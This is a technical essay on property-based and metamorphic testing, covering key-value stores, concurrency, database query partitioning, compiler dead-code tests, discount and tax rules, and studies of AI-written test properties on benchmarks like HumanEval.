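The kidney formula always returns the same estimate for the same measurements, but the results of many programs also depend on earlier calls. The balance that a bank's software returns, for example, depends on every earlier deposit and withdrawal, so testing a single call isn't enough. The input to a test is instead a sequence of calls, the output is the list of their results, and a property must hold after every sequence.

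The definitions of soundness, completeness and strength still apply if we treat a stateful program as a function from call sequences to results, but there are far more inputs. A store with two keys and two possible values allows four different insertions, two lookups and two deletions. These eight calls can form 4,096 sequences of four calls and more than a billion sequences of ten.

### A key-value store

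Antithesis' video course *An Introduction to Property-Based Testing* tests a key-value store, a program that keeps one value under each key. Two of the properties it checks are that a lookup returns the value just inserted and that it returns nothing after a deletion. The course creates stores to test by sending random messages to an empty one, so real clients could produce every state it tests.

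The following store has both properties and is still wrong. It has eight slots and puts each item in slot `key % 8`, or in the next free slot if another key is already there. (The example assumes that the slots never all fill up.)

```python
class Store:
    def __init__(self):
        self.slots = [None] * 8

    def find(self, key):
        i = key % 8
        while self.slots[i] and self.slots[i][0] != key:
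            i = (i + 1) % 8
        return i

    def insert(self, key, value):
        self.slots[self.find(key)] = (key, value)

    def get(self, key):
        item = self.slots[self.find(key)]
        return item[1] if item else None

    def delete(self, key):
        self.slots[self.find(key)] = None
```

Four calls expose the bug:

| Call | Slot 1 afterwards | Slot 2 afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
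| `insert(1, "a")` | key 1 | empty | |
| `insert(9, "b")` | key 1 | key 9 | |
| `delete(1)` | empty | key 9 | |
| `get(9)` | empty | key 9 | `None`, should be `"b"` |

Key 9 belongs in slot 1 but had to move to slot 2. After the deletion, the search for key 9 starts at slot 1, finds it empty and stops. The course's two properties can't reveal this, because each of them looks up the same key that it has just inserted or deleted. The missing property is that a call about one key `j` must not affect a different key `k`:

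```python
before = store.get(k)
store.delete(j)
assert store.get(k) == before
```

The set of properties is complete once it also includes the same condition for `insert` and the condition that a new store returns nothing for any key. Each property gives the result of a lookup after one more call, so by induction the properties together determine every lookup after any sequence of calls. This argument assumes that `get` doesn't change the store, which a test can check by running the same calls on two new stores, with extra lookups on only one. All of these properties are oracle-free.

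Instead of writing all these laws, a tester can compare every result with that of a simplified *model*, as Hughes did for search trees. For a key-value store the model is an ordinary Python dictionary, and for a queue it is a list. This *model-based testing* uses the model as an oracle, but a dictionary is easy to trust. With either method, the generator should again draw from only a few keys.

### Overlapping calls

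The course's store handles one message at a time. Its `insert` also returns the old value, or nothing if the key is new. Suppose a faster version handles several messages at once, and two clients insert different values under the same new key:

| Client | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | `insert("x", 1)` | `None` |
| B | `insert("x", 2)` | `None` |

Either result could be correct alone, but not both. If A's insertion came first, B should have received 1, and if B's came first, A should have received 2. Both calls probably looked up the old value before either stored its new one.

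Results are *linearizable* if making the same calls one at a time, in some order, would give the same results. A call that finished before another began must come first in that order. Without this condition, results would count as linearizable even if a store finished inserting a value and then returned nothing to a later lookup, because the lookup could be placed before the insert.

A program can test for this by running the calls on the dictionary in different orders. Ten calls that all overlap have 3,628,800 possible orders, and no known method is fast in every case. Checking one proposed order is quick, though, so a store that reports the order it used is much easier to test.

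A tester without a model can run the orders on the store itself, one call at a time. This test needs no oracle, but it detects only errors that overlapping calls cause. The store with eight slots would pass, since it also loses key 9 when the calls come one by one. Timing is another difficulty, because the same calls can succeed a thousand times and then fail once.

Databases let users group several operations into a *transaction*, which should take effect as a whole or not at all. *Detecting Transactional Bugs in Database Engines via Graph-Based Oracle Construction* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how to test transactions without needing known answers, by constructing equivalent versions of the same test.

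### Splitting a database query

A dictionary can't serve as a model for a database that runs SQL, the standard query language, and often another database can't either. The slides for *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* quote the makers of CockroachDB, who say they can't use PostgreSQL as an oracle because the same query can mean slightly different things in the two systems.

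Rigger and Su (2020), in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, compare a database with itself. A condition in SQL is true, false or, if a value is missing, null. These three queries must therefore return every row of the table exactly once between them:

```sql
SELECT * FROM people WHERE age > 30;
SELECT * FROM people WHERE NOT (age > 30);
SELECT * FROM people WHERE (age > 30) IS NULL;
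```

The test compares the combined rows of the three parts with the result of `SELECT * FROM people`. It can check summaries in a similar way. The table's maximum must equal the largest of the parts' maxima, and its average must equal the total of the parts' sums divided by the total of their counts.

Rigger and Su found 175 bugs in widely used databases, 77 of which produced wrong results. In an example from the slides, MySQL returned a row for a query that combined two tables without a condition, but not for any of the three queries with conditions. In a later report to MySQL, a query counted 25 rows, but the counts from its three parts added up to 2,525.

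The relation can't detect a condition that the database always evaluates incorrectly in the same way. If the database treated `>` as `>=`, a 30-year-old would move from the second query's result to the first, and the total would stay the same. For a table of four different rows, each of the three queries could return any of 16 sets of rows, which makes 4,096 combinations. Of these, 81 pass, because each row can be in any one of the three results, but only one. The relation therefore provides about 5.7 of the 12 bits needed to single out the right combination. Like a round trip, it catches lost data but not misplaced data. It also misses a lost row if the query without a condition loses the same row.

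Zhang and Rigger (2025), in *Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing*, use another relation, in which replacing part of a query with its value should not change the result. In SQLite, they ran a query whose condition was a smaller query. Run separately, the smaller query returned 0, which SQLite treats as false, so the full query should have counted no rows, but it counted one. Zhang and Rigger found 24 wrong-result bugs in five databases this way, and according to their analysis, query partitioning could have found only 12 of them. Their relation can miss bugs in a similar way, because the database computes the replacement value itself, and the results agree if it makes the same mistake both times.

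A third approach is to run the same query with different *query plans* (the steps a database uses to find the answer) and compare the results. Ba and Rigger (2024), in *Keep It Simple*, show a MySQL query that adds up a bank customer's transactions. It returned 99,990 by default, but 0 when an added instruction made MySQL process the query's two tables in the opposite order. This test can't detect a mistake that every plan shares.

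These relations find mostly different bugs. Ba and Rigger found 21 wrong-result bugs by comparing plans. Query partitioning and another earlier relation, which moves a condition to a different part of the query, could not have found 17 of them. Comparing plans missed 35 of 40 bugs that those two relations had found.

### Removing code that never runs

A compiler's output is a program, so a test usually has to run that program to check it. An obvious metamorphic relation is that replacing `x` with `x + 0` in the source code should not change the program's behaviour. But Regehr points out in *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code* that compilers simplify such changes away before the changes reach most of the compiler's complicated code.

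Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, found a better change:

1. Run a program on some input and record which lines run.
2. Delete some of the lines that didn't run.
3. Compile the shorter program, run it on the same input and require the same output.

The deleted lines can't affect this run, but the compiler has to produce code that works for every possible input, so it may optimise the shorter program quite differently. One test program had a function with ten checks, each of which would stop the program if a value was wrong. All the values were right, so Le and colleagues could delete what five of the checks did on failure. The function was then short enough for the Clang compiler to copy its body into the place where it was called. Two optimisations then conflicted, and the compiled program no longer set up its data correctly. Clang had compiled the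 longer version correctly.

In eleven months, the method found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and in LLVM, the software that Clang is built on. Of these, 95 made the compiled program behave incorrectly. Randomly generated programs exposed almost all the bugs, but the bugs could affect ordinary software too. Someone later reported that GCC had compiled a video player incorrectly, and the cause was a bug that Le and colleagues had already reported.

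As in the compiler test described earlier, the original program must avoid undefined operations. The test also misses any error that affects both versions in the same way. For example, if a compiler rounds −7/2 in the wrong direction at every optimisation setting, both programs print the same wrong number. Even a compiler that turns every program into one that prints nothing would pass.

Stromberger, Hochrainer and colleagues (2026), in *Soliduzz*, put both versions into the same program, so that the relation applies to every input instead of one chosen in advance. In Python, a small example would be:

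```python
covered = False
original = x + 1
if x < 10:
    original = original + 2
    covered = True

changed = x + 1
if x < 10:
    changed = changed + 2 if covered else changed + 3

assert original == changed
```

The `+ 3` never runs, whatever `x` is, so the assertion can fail only if the compiler makes a mistake. Other tests compare two ways of computing a value, for example `f(x) + f(x)` and `2 * f(x)`. These can catch a compiler that always gets multiplication wrong, as long as it doesn't make a matching error in addition. Stromberger and colleagues found 24 bugs in three compilers for Ethereum contracts, programs that often control money and are hard to correct after release. Six of the bugs made the compiler produce wrong code, 17 caused internal errors, and one kept the compiler from finishing.

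### Reusable properties for Spark and Flink

Each of these database relations needs its own hand-written test procedure. *Properties with Holes* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses general principles with gaps that a developer can fill in. The paper tests Spark and Flink, two systems that process large tables, often on many computers at once.

One of the seven principles relates a summary of all rows to the same summary for each group of rows. A developer supplies the summary and the relation. For example, the total count must equal the sum of the group counts, and the overall average must lie between the smallest and largest group averages. The tool then generates tables and processing steps to test the property in many contexts. The seven principles gave 207 properties, and the parts developers supplied averaged about 20 lines of code each.

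The property for averages is weak, but it exposed a bug in Flink. A column contained 2,147,483,647 twice and 1 once, and an earlier step paired every row with each of two rows from another table. This made two copies of every row, which shouldn't change the average of 1,431,655,765. Flink returned 0 because it added the numbers in a type too small to hold the sum. The check caught the error because 0 is below the smallest group average, which was 1, but it would have missed a wrong answer of 5. Without the earlier step, Flink returned the right average, so testing the function by itself would have missed the bug.

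The tool found 17 new wrong-result bugs, seven in Spark and ten in Flink. In two 12-hour runs, 37 of its 194 reported violations were false alarms, mostly due to rounding or sums too large for their type.

Wu and colleagues also examined all 178 fixed Spark issues from 2020 to 2025 that were labelled as correctness problems. They excluded 107 as outside the tool's scope, including 49 that involved data sources, file formats or the catalogue of stored tables, and 18 that involved continuous data streams, several computers or unpredictable results. They could test 65 of the other 71. For 55 of these, the principles could express a property that catches the bug, which is 85% of the testable issues but 31% of all 178. The count of 55 is also generous, because an AI model had access to the bug reports when it filled in the gaps. Given those properties but not the data that triggered the bugs,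 the tool found 26 of the 55 bugs within 600 generated tests per bug.

### Ten programs in five domains

Naziri and colleagues studied tests that an AI agent wrote for a wider range of software: the deep learning libraries JAX and PyTorch, the databases PostgreSQL and ArangoDB, the system programs OpenSSH and cronie, the compilers GCC and Clang, and vLLM and SGLang, which run language models for many users at once. They classified 500 of the tests by their main check and weighted the results to represent all the tests:

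| Main check | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| A condition on the outcome of one call | 54% |
| A relation between two runs | 21.3% |
| A comparison with another implementation, function or mode | 19.3% |
| A round trip | 3.5% |
| The program doesn't crash | 1.5% |

The mix of checks varies by domain. About half of the tests for deep learning libraries compare the output with that of another run or implementation, often the numerical library NumPy. A language model's response has no single right value, so some tests for the programs that run these models check that the response is the same whether it arrives all at once or in pieces.

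The 54% in the first row include tests that calculate the expected output themselves, so not all of them are oracle-free. For cronie, a job scheduler, the agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the schedule format. In this format, `*/2` in the last field means every second day of the week, starting on Sunday. The test failed because cronie's list of upcoming runs included midnight on a Monday.

Naziri and colleagues reported 180 bugs. Of these, 156 were wrong results, which a test that only looks for crashes would miss, and the other 24 were crashes, unhandled errors or programs that never finished. Maintainers had confirmed 109 of the bugs and rejected three. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new.

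The researchers read and reproduced each bug before reporting it, so the low rejection rate doesn't mean that the agent's properties were reliable. When they examined 30 random failures from a separate run, only nine were real bugs. The small number of crashes is partly due to what the tests checked for. In a 12-hour comparison, a specialised tool crashed the two compilers in 23 different ways, while the agent's tests crashed them in four.

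### Hidden state, outside effects and missing models

Stateful programs can still have strong properties. For example, a few short laws determine every lookup in a key-value store. Properties are harder to check when a program's results don't reveal its state. Cronie reads a file in which each line is either a job to run or a setting, such as the address for error messages. The manual defines which is which, but cronie doesn't report how it has interpreted a line. The agent got around this by using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings. Its test writes 1,000 settings followed by the line to be checked. If cronie takes that last line for a setting, the file is over the limit and produces an error. If it takes the line for a job, the file is accepted.

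Naziri and colleagues call this problem low *observability*. They suggest adding probes that expose a program's internal decisions, but did not try this. The trick works only because cronie has a limit and the agent knew about it, and the same kind of trick is not possible with many programs. For example, a key-value store could keep a copy of every deleted value on its disk and still answer every lookup correctly, so no sequence of calls would reveal the copies.

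Effects outside the program cause a similar problem. Antithesis lists "never double charge the customer" among the properties worth testing, but a web shop may show the same confirmation page whether it has charged a card once or twice. A tester can replace the payment company with a stand-in that records every charge. However, the real company might take the money and lose the connection before confirming. If the stand-in never does that, the test won't reveal whether the shop would charge the card again.

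Other programs show all their results but have no small model. A dictionary can model a key-value store, and 92 lines were enough to model cronie's schedules, but a model of everything PostgreSQL accepts would itself be a database, with its own bugs. Testers can still check relations between query results, but a database that consistently treats `>` as `>=` can pass all of those checks. A single row whose age equals the query's cutoff would expose that mistake, though someone would have to work out the right answer by hand.

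## Business logic and integration code with unstated requirements

A database that treats `>` as `>=` gives wrong results only for values equal to the cutoff. Business software has many cutoffs, such as the order value at which delivery becomes free or the income at which a higher tax rate starts. To test one, a tester has to know which side the borderline case belongs on, and can't work that out from general facts about orders or incomes.

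This suggests an argument that such code can't have a short and complete set of properties:

1. The right behaviour of a pricing rule or a tax table is a set of choices that people made.
2. Those choices don't follow from any general law.
3. A complete set of properties therefore has to list every choice, so it grows as long as the code.

The first two steps hold up well. The third is right about the choices but often wrong about the length.

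### A discount and a refund

Suppose a shop asks for this: "Members get 10% off orders of $100 or more. Customers can return items for a refund." Without knowing anything else about the shop, a programmer can write down some general properties:

- No charge or refund is negative, and no charge exceeds the sum of the list prices.
- The order of the items in the basket doesn't matter.
- Money is conserved. A customer who returns everything gets back exactly what they paid, and one who returns nothing gets nothing.
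- Sending the same payment request twice charges the customer once.

Here are the pricing rules that two programs apply to members' orders, with prices in cents. Both programs also store the number of each payment request and ignore repeated requests.

```python
def off(amount):
    return amount - amount // 10

def price_a(items):
    total = sum(items)
    return off(total) if total >= 10000 else total

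def refund_a(bought, kept):
    return max(0, price_a(bought) - price_a(kept))

def price_b(items):
    if sum(items) < 10000:
        return sum(items)
    return sum(off(item) for item in items)

def refund_b(bought, kept):
    if sum(bought) < 10000:
        return sum(bought) - sum(kept)
    return price_b(bought) - sum(off(item) for item in kept)
```

Both programs satisfy all the properties, but they charge different amounts. For ten items at $10.99, program A charges $98.91 and program B charges $99.00, because A rounds the discount once and B rounds it for each item. The refunds differ more. A member who buys items for $60 and $45 pays $94.50 under both programs. If they return the $45 item, A refunds $34.50, since a $60 order doesn't qualify for the discount. B refunds $40.50, because it lets the member keep the discount on the other item.

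The general properties do catch some mistakes:

| Mistake | Property that catches it |
|---|---|
| Only items scanned after the total reaches $100 get the discount | Order of items |
| The shop refunds list prices instead of the prices paid | Money conserved |
| The app resends a payment after losing the connection | Repeated request |
| The discount is 20% | None |
| The program rounds per item, but the shop wants it to round per order | None |
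| Customers who aren't members get the discount | None |
| The program checks membership on the delivery date instead of the order date | None |

Program A also needs its `max` because of these properties. Without it, a member who bought items for $95 and $8 would pay $92.70, return the $8 item and get a refund of −$2.30, because the $95 item alone costs more than the two together did after the discount. The test exposes the problem, but it doesn't show whether the refund should be zero or the $7.20 the member paid for the item.

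### Choices that no general law settles

A dispute between the pub chain J D Wetherspoon and the British tax authority over how to round tax reached the European Court of Justice. *J D Wetherspoon* (Sharpston, 2008), an opinion that one of the court's advisers wrote before the judges ruled, sets out the facts. At the time, value-added tax made up 7/47 of a price, which rarely comes to a whole number of pence. Until 2004 the company rounded the tax on each customer's total to the nearest penny. It then began rounding down, first to a tenth of a penny for each product and then to a whole penny for the total. On a single £2 drink the exact tax is 29.79p, so the old method gives 30p and the new one 29p, and a test that the tax is within a penny of the exact amount accepts both.

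Sharpston found no European rule on how to round, or on whether to round per item, per customer or per accounting period. The general principle that the tax must be proportional to the price favours methods that round as few times as possible and whose errors cancel out. More than one method met that standard, and the court left the choice to each country, as the magazine Taxation (2009) reported. Britain let businesses that invoice other businesses round down, but generally not retailers, so the correct tax on the same sale could depend on the seller.

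Income tax has a similar mix of general principles and arbitrary numbers. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, use the example of a single American who pays 10% on the first $11,600 of income and 12% on the next part. On $20,000 the tax is $2,168. An obvious property is that a higher income never means less tax, but a program that wrongly charges 12% on the whole $20,000, giving $2,400, can also satisfy it.

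Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues propose comparing rates of change. One of their relations takes several incomes within the 12% bracket and requires the tax on each extra dollar to differ by less than 12 cents. A flat 12% tax passes because the difference is zero, although they present the relation as a way to reject flat taxes. A flat tax does fail another of their tests, which checks for a jump in the rate at the boundary between brackets. But someone has to look up the $11,600 boundary in the law for that test, and unless the test also includes the rates, a program that charges 9% and 13% would pass.

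They also report that a language model may apply the highest rate to the whole income. This mistake violates a more general property, that an extra dollar of income shouldn't add more than a dollar of tax. An increase in income from $11,600 to $11,601 would raise the tax from $1,160 to $1,392.12. But some real taxes have such jumps, so a tester has to read the law to know whether this property should hold.

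A change in the law can also make a sound property unsound. Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, worked with tax experts to turn official US guidance into 16 metamorphic relations, which they tested on the open-source program OpenTaxSolver. They found bugs, including one in the 2020 version, which didn't properly check the income limit for a tax credit for low earners. But the relation that exposed this bug contains the limit itself, $56,844 for a married couple filing together, and the limit changes from year to year. Another relation is based on a rule that married people who file separately can't receive the credit, which was the law in 2020 but not in 2021.

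### How long a complete set has to be

An American income tax table for one type of taxpayer has seven rates and six thresholds. If each of these 13 numbers could take any of 1,000 values, there would be $10^{39}$ possible tables, and identifying one would take about 130 bits. Any set of properties that fully specifies the table must therefore contain the 13 numbers in some form, unless a general rule eliminates most of the possible tables. Sorting has no such numbers, so two short conditions are enough to specify it.

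The code can be much longer than its list of choices, though. A payroll system also stores records, reads forms and corrects past payments, but testing its tax calculation takes the same 13 numbers whether the system has a thousand lines or a million. The set of properties is as long as the code only if the code contains little besides choices, as in the discount example. But a complete set of properties for all of US tax law would be enormous, however compact the software. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues put the law at over 2,600 pages of statutes, or nearly 9,000 with the regulations and rulings.

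General properties can reduce the number of examples a tester needs. If the shop's discount is the same percentage on every qualifying order, knowing that a $200 order costs $180 is enough to set the rate at 10% for all of them. The tester needs roughly one example per business choice, such as the discount rate, instead of one per possible order. But each example is a stored expected output, so the tests still depend on some known answers.

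Writing all the numbers into the properties has a similar effect. A property that contains the whole tax table can compute the expected tax, so it is a second implementation and can contain the same mistake about the law as the program.

### Written, unwritten and undecided requirements

The request in the discount example states the rate, but it may leave two gaps that need different remedies. The accountant may know that the shop rounds once per order, though nobody wrote it down. And perhaps nobody has thought about a return that takes an order below $100.

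When requirements are written down, giving them to whoever writes the tests helps a great deal. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), a model wrote small Python functions from short requests, including one for splitting a sum of money. Another model then wrote tests, and failed tests led to repairs. The final code was correct 38 percentage points more often when the test writer saw a list of the detailed rules than when it saw only the request and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. In a separate comparison with 30 bugs, a test writer given the rules in an ordinary paragraph caught 27, while one that planned its tests carefully without the rules caught 2.

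Some of this gap arises because Haeri and Ghelichi chose tasks whose requests leave out rules that the final check enforces. The gap was even larger on six tasks with rules from published standards, such as the check digit in a book's ISBN. The rules made no difference on eight tasks where the algorithm was the hard part, which fits the contrast between sorting and postage.

Even without the rules, a property-based test generator caught 28 of the 30 bugs. But it also invented requirements, so some of its test failures would be false alarms. With the shop, it could easily assume that adding an item never lowers the total, but a member with $99 of goods who adds a $1 item pays $90 instead of $99.

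If a requirement is unwritten but somebody knows it, the remedy is to ask them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, one user might want `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and another `[1, 3, 4]`, with every repeated number gone. Each reading has its own complete set of properties, and only the user can say which is right. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) examined AI-written programs that a verifier had proved to meet their specifications. For this same task, the user wanted the second reading but GPT-4 had specified the first, so the program was wrong even though its proof was valid.

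TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri describes, looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. The user can answer yes, no or undefined. For the shop, asking whether a member who returns the $45 item should get $34.50 would separate programs A and B. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The tool can't ask about a choice that all the candidates make in the same way, such as rounding per order.

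When a requirement hasn't been decided, there is no answer to look up, and a test can only show that the decision is missing, as the refund of −$2.30 did. A model that writes code for such a case has to choose a policy, and a model that writes the properties may choose the same one. The code and the properties then match, even though nobody at the shop has approved the policy.

### Where a property gets its authority

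When a test fails, the programmer may ask why the property should count for more than the code. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes or acts as the check in a test, and sorted them by what one could point to in defence of the verdict. The last column applies their categories to program A's refund of $34.50:

| Source of authority | Studies | What a tester could point to |
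|---|---|---|
| A description of the intended behaviour | 35 | The shop's returns policy |
| The code or its existing tests | 17 | What the program refunds now |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 | What shops usually do |
| A person's criteria | 7 | The owner's answer |
| Another implementation | 5 | A second refund program |
| An earlier version | 2 | Last year's program |
| Crashes and malformed output | 0 | The program didn't crash |

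A test based on the shop's returns policy deserves more trust than an identical test based on a model's guess. In 42 of the 83 studies, the check needed no specification. Such checks are useful for undocumented code, but they can't determine what a particular shop wants unless they involve somebody who knows. Mughal and Bilal also found that 38 studies reported checks that were too weak and 11 reported checks that were too strict. These are counts of studies that mention a problem, so they don't show how often it occurs.

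The most direct test of documents as a source is Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*. They used 25 applications that coding agents had built from detailed requirements documents. One testing agent had to write down properties from the document before it could look at the code. Another saw only the code. A separate model then reviewed the failed tests without knowing which agent had written them, and counted 169 probable bugs:

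| | Document first | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Probable bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Found by this agent alone | 56 | 43 |

Errors in calculations or in how the application's state changes made up 61% of the bugs that only the first agent found, compared with 31% of those that only the second, code-only agent found. For instance, the document for a photo-sharing application says that following a public account takes effect immediately. But if a user had asked to follow an account while it was private and tried again after it became public, the request stayed pending. The code-only agent was better at finding inputs that the program handled badly, such as an empty quantity in a shopping cart, which was silently changed to one item.

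A chat application shows why the document matters even if both agents find the same bug. The code checked in two places whether one member may remove another, and the two checks gave different results for members of equal rank. The document allows removal in that case, so the interface was hiding the remove button by mistake, and the code that carried out the removal was correct. The code-only agent proposed changing the correct check to match the wrong one.

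Shukla and colleagues used unusually thorough requirements documents, and they expect the method to work less well with thin or outdated ones. People checked only 25 of the probable bugs and agreed with the model that those were real. The two agents also had different instructions, so the smaller number of tests may not be due to the document.

Companies have begun to sell tools that take this approach. In *Does your code match your spec?*, Kiro describes its own coding tool, which writes a specification, turns the requirements into property-based tests and checks its code against them. If the code and the specification disagree, the tool can prompt the developer to choose whether to change the code, the specification or the test. Kiro says the method finds bugs more effectively than ordinary tests, but gives no measurements. Its main example is a traffic-light simulator in which two directions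 must never be green at once, a requirement that lights would also satisfy if they always stayed red.

### Outside services and matters of taste

Code that connects to an outside service depends on choices that another company made and can change. Suppose a payment service publishes a *schema*, a description of the fields in each message, in which `amount` is a whole number. The schema doesn't specify whether 1050 means $10.50 or $1,050. A programmer who guesses wrong will probably build the same guess into the *mock*, the stand-in for the service that the tests use. Every property then passes, even though the code could charge real customers a hundred times too much.

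A *contract test* checks that the service's real messages still match the schema, so it catches a renamed field. But it would miss a change in meaning, such as the service sending "accepted" before the money arrives instead of after. The shop can find such a change by comparing its records with the payment company's monthly statement. This comparison applies the "money is conserved" property, and it works because the statement doesn't depend on the programmer's guess about what "accepted" means.

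Properties can be very useful for checking code where a system connects to others, if people put enough work into the tests. *Happiness U-Curve* (Kim, 2026), a set of conference slides, describes tests of a new authorization system, which decides who may do what. Developers had already formally verified the core logic, so the tests examined its assumptions about the systems around it. They used about 80 handwritten property checks. Tests with a better generator of valid inputs found 28% more problems before release than tests with a hand-coded one.

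Some requirements are hard to state at all. A test can check that a web page's buttons fit on the screen and that no text overlaps, but an ugly page can still pass. In Mughal and Bilal's review, many of the studies of apps and other visual software let a model judge the result from its own knowledge. Such a judgment may be useful, but it is closer to a second opinion than a property. A developer whom Goldstein and colleagues interviewed at Jane Street described the same difficulty with ordinary output. He could tell at a glance whether an example looked right, but found it hard to turn that judgment into a rule.

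### Invariants that nobody wrote down

In 16 of the 30 interviews at Jane Street, developers said that writing specifications slowed them down. One developer said that the most common failure was not knowing what to test, and another described a server whose "nuanced behavior" didn't fit logical properties. Comparisons with another implementation or a model came up in 17 interviews, and round trips came up in 11. According to one participant, property-based testing is most useful for "a really good abstraction with a complicated implementation". A discount rule, though, often has a simple implementation and no abstraction behind it. Nearly all the participants liked property-based testing, so programmers elsewhere may find even fewer uses for it.

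But developers may have trouble naming properties even if the code has many. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (2024) reports that researchers later expressed dozens of legal requirements in the same form as the 16 tax relations. Shukla and colleagues' agents also found rules that apply far beyond one product. In a source-control application, every change that the server accepts must appear in the project's history, but when two people wrote at once, one accepted change disappeared. In an events application, new members must be able to log in with the username they registered. Some couldn't, because the program altered certain characters before storing the name, and no requirements document mentioned this.

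The shop has such an invariant too: the order in which a member returns items shouldn't change the total refund. Suppose members can return items one at a time, and program A refunds any amount they have paid, net of earlier refunds, above the price of the remaining items. A member buys items for $95, $60 and $8 and pays $146.70. Returning the $60 item and then the $8 item brings refunds of $54.00 and nothing. Returning them in the opposite order brings refunds of $7.20 and $44.50, which is $2.30 less in total, so program A violates the invariant. Program B satisfies it, and would still do so if the discount were 20%.

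## The share of benchmark and training tasks with strong properties

Anyone who wants to train a code model on properties needs to know what share of the available problems have strong ones, but no published study seems to have measured it. Figures from the nearest studies range from 18% to 98%, mostly because the studies count different things.

### What a census would need

Four things have to be settled before anyone can count:

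- *A population of tasks.* Short Python exercises and bug reports from real projects will give different answers.
- *A threshold of strength.* Rejecting every wrong program in a sample of 25 is much easier than determining the output.
- *A rule about who writes the properties.* In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, GPT-4 wrote correct tests for 21% of the properties that the documentation of 40 Python functions supports. The other 79% were there to be written, so a low share can reflect the writer and not the tasks.
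- *A ban on reference solutions.* Nearly every benchmark problem comes with a correct program, and a comparison with it rejects any wrong output. If that counted as a property, the share would be close to 100%.

The ban is hard to apply because a complete property can itself be a way to compute the answer. The six tasks below, which are hand-picked illustrations and not a sample, show how much the results depend on how it is applied.

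| Task | Where it comes from | True properties | Do they determine the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put jobs in an order that respects their dependencies | Programming contests | Each job appears once, after every job it depends on | Yes |
| `fib`: the nth Fibonacci number | HumanEval | The first two are 0 and 1, and each later one is the sum of the two before it | Yes, but they are also a program |
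| *Continuous Subarray Sum*: do two or more neighbouring items add up to a multiple of `k`? | LeetCode, a site with practice problems | The answer is yes exactly when such a stretch exists | Yes, but the check is a slow solution |
| `easter`: the date of Easter in the Western calendar | The Python library dateutil | It is a Sunday from 22 March to 25 April | No, five dates remain each year |
| *Color the Map Extreme*: the fewest colours that keep neighbouring countries distinct | Programming contests | The number is from 1 to 4 | No |
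| `rich_format_error`: print an error message | The Python library Typer | It doesn't crash, and the message mentions the error | No, the wording is a choice |

All six tasks (100%) have some true property. The properties determine the answer for three of them (50%), or for only one (17%) if a second way of computing the answer doesn't count.

Whether a property finds bugs also depends on which bugs the code has. The rule that Easter falls on a Sunday catches a version of `easter` that is a day late, but not one that returns the second Sunday in April every year. A study that reports many bugs shows that the properties were worth running, but gives little evidence of how many other bugs they would miss.

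### HumanEval and MBPP

HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python exercises that test solutions on examples with known outputs. MBPP has 974 exercises. In the study by Endres and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote a postcondition that rejected every sampled wrong program for 101 of the HumanEval problems, or 62%. A current model would probably do better, but some of GPT-4's postconditions may just recompute the answer.

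Pawagi (2025), in *PropertyEval*, offers property-based tests for all 164 HumanEval problems, which sounds like the missing count. However, each test consists of a generator of valid inputs and this comparison:

```python
f(*args) == ground_truth(*args)
```

Here `ground_truth` is a correct solution adapted from the benchmark, so these are differential tests. They don't show that any of the 164 problems has a strong property. The generators are still useful. For example, one exercise asks whether a text ends in a letter that stands alone after a space. Its generator uses only five letters, four digits and the space, so that this case comes up often.

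In *From Prompts to Properties*, Bose (2025) took 100 random problems from each benchmark. Two older open models, StarCoder and CodeLlama, listed properties for each problem and then wrote solutions. Depending on the model and benchmark, 43% to 52% of the solutions met all the properties, 29% to 32% met some, and 18% to 23% failed.

On MBPP, 52% of StarCoder's solutions met all the properties. On ordinary tests, StarCoder scored 49.1% with a single attempt and 58.8% when at least one of ten attempts had to pass. Bose concludes from the 58.8% score that ordinary tests may overestimate correctness, but the single-attempt score is lower than 52%. Some of the properties rely on an oracle. In the paper's example, "the output is in ascending order" becomes the test `solution(lst) == sorted(lst)`.

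Holloway, Wang and colleagues made a more careful comparison in *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*. They took programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 that had already passed the ordinary tests of HumanEval or MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, and checked them against properties written by language models. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs failed a property. On MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed a hidden set of tests still failed a property.

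Some of those failures could be false alarms. Holloway and colleagues repeated the evaluation with properties from different models and got similar rates, so the result doesn't depend on one model's way of writing properties. This wouldn't reveal a misreading that all the models share, however. Their manual audit is better evidence because it found that in 26% of the failures, the property had exposed a real bug in the benchmark's reference solution. The other failures could be a mixture of false alarms and wrong programs that the tests had missed.

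These percentages don't measure how strong the properties are, because they leave out the wrong programs that the properties missed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 passing programs fail a property, and all 50 are in fact wrong. The properties caught every wrong program if there were only those 50, but just a tenth of them if there were 500.

*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment on programs known to be wrong. Of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, 21 failed an extended set of tests. The experiment used 16 of these, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both properties and ordinary examples for each. The properties and the examples each caught 11 of the 16 bugs, and together they caught 13. People had first removed the faulty tests, 7 of the 146 property tests and 48 of the 468 examples.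 Those rates suggest that stating a true property was easier for the model than working out a right answer.

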